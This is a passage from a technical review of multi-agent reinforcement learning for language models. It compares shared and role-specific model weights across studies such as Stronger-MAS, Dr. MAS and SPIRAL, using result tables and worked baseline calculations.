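Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a direct comparison in *Stronger-MAS*. They trained two-agent teams using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. In coding, one agent writes a program and the other writes tests for it. In math, one reasons directly and the other uses code. In puzzles, one uses tools and the other checks the output and acts. Each agent receives a team reward plus a reward for its own part of the work.

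Their method, AT-GRPO, changes which outputs GRPO compares. After the first turn, the conversation differs between attempts, so rewards from different attempts are no longer for answers to the same prompt. At every turn, AT-GRPO samples four replies from an agent, compares only those four, and continues with the best one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, one per role | 8B, shared | 8B, one per role |
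|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (box pushing) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (route finding) | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (coding) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
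| OlympiadBench (math) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Separate models did at least as well as a shared one on every coding test. Zhao and colleagues report an average advantage of 3.05 points at 1.7B, although the scores in the table imply 2.4. They attribute the advantage to the difference between writing code and testing it, and argue that the math roles overlap enough for each to benefit from the other's data. The 1.7B result on OlympiadBench fits this explanation, but at 8B separate models lead on both AIME exams. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even a seven-point lead is about two problems.

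Training made the separate models very different. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of the two 1.7B models trained for Plan-Path, success fell from 96% to 6%. But a single shared model reached 96% on the same task, so one set of weights could support both roles when the prompt specified the role. On Sokoban with 8B models, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than whether the roles shared a model, and ordinary GRPO reached only 30%.

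### A baseline for each role

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. MAS* that GRPO's group average can destabilise a team's training. Some agents act in only some attempts, so the average reward over all attempts may be a poor standard for judging them.

Suppose a team tries a question five times and succeeds four times, so $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. Its search agent acts once in each of two attempts, one a success and the other a failure. GRPO gives the search agent advantages of +0.5 and −2, so the failure counts four times as much as the success. If we compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from only the two attempts in which the search agent acted, the advantages are +1 and −1.

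Feng and colleagues derive the approximate effect on the squared size of agent $k$'s gradient. Compared with using the agent's own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the group average multiplies it by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In the example this factor is 2.1. Their remedy, Dr. MAS, uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation.

The tests used both shared and separate models. The math team has a solver and a verifier that can trigger another attempt. The search team has a search agent, an answer agent, and a verifier that decides whether to look for more evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

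| Task and model | Shared, GRPO | Separate, GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Separate, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 28.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |

With ordinary GRPO, the separate 7B search models did very badly because the team learned to stop calling the search agent. Anyone who tested only GRPO could have concluded that sharing was better by 13.5 points, but with Dr. MAS the separate models led by 1.3 points. Across the Dr. MAS results, neither design was consistently better, and the largest difference was 2.1 points.

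*SPIRAL* (2025) uses a separate baseline for each role when one language model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. One side may have a built-in advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe, so the two sides can have different expected returns even though they use the same weights.

Suppose the first player wins 90% of games, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The average reward over both players is 0, so training with a common baseline discourages almost everything the second player does, including good moves in games it was always likely to lose. If the second player has its own baseline of −0.8, a loss has an advantage of only −0.2, while a win has an advantage of 1.8. The common baseline still gives updates that point in the right direction on average, but they are much noisier. The average squared advantage is 1 with a common baseline and 0.36 with separate ones.

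*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of when specialised models learn from less data. It compares one policy that writes an entire answer with separate policies that each write a part. If the parts earn their rewards independently, the number of samples that separate policies need depends mainly on the hardest part. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and separate policies lose some of their advantage. The analysis assumes that training finds the best policy for the data, so it can't predict failures like the one in the 7B search team.

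### Experts for different phases

Partial sharing is also possible within a language model. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the February 2026 paper that measured persistent gradient conflict between phases of a task, proposes one such method. The paper covers a single agent, so its results are only indirect evidence about agents with different roles.

*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts* keeps the pretrained model frozen and trains four sets of small additions to its weights, called experts. At each step, a router chooses one expert based on the goal, the current observation and recent history. The policy update changes only that expert's weights, so phases that use different experts can't overwrite each other's learning. A penalty for changing experts cuts switches from 45 to about eight per episode.

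The method improved on a strong single-policy baseline by 7.7% on household tasks and 14.9% on web shopping. In 75% of the baseline's training batches, easy tasks contributed more than half the loss. The paper attributes the baseline's weakness to these tasks taking up 75% of the parameters, but the figure doesn't measure how the model uses its weights.

A multi-agent version could give each role its own expert and share the rest of the model. Each expert would add few weights because it consists of low-rank matrices. At the rank used in the paper (32), the addition to a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about 3% as many weights as the matrix itself. Comparing this version with full sharing and with separate models would show whether roles need more than a few weights of their own.

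### What pretraining changes

A new network has to learn from rewards what each one-hot agent ID implies, whereas a pretrained language model can already respond to a description of its role. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, two copies of the 8B model without further training solved 71% of the Plan-Path problems, compared with 12% for a single agent. Some of that gain may come from the team's tool-using role, which the single agent lacked.

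Pretraining also gives separate models a common starting point. Zhao and colleagues started both roles from the same base model, so the agents already had a common language. They should agree on signals more easily than the separate Q-networks did in the prisoners' riddle. But they also start with the same tendencies, unlike small networks with different random weights.

The failures of small labelled networks therefore don't show that a language model will fail the same way. The labelled network that failed on the particle task had about 18,000 weights, while the shared 1.7B model handled two very different roles in Plan-Path. The language-model studies don't rule out gradient conflict either. Feng and colleagues' training curves show the size of each agent's gradients, but not whether those gradients point in opposite directions.

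Other findings depend on Q-learning. GRPO has no action values, so the sudden joint switches in the XOR game and the shrinking action-value gaps in Weng and Lee's experiment don't apply to it. Old data is also less of a concern, because Jha and colleagues trained on data at most four updates old.

The comparison of computing requirements changes too, because three separate 7B models have 21 billion weights to train. Feng and colleagues made training them practical by moving idle models out of GPU memory.
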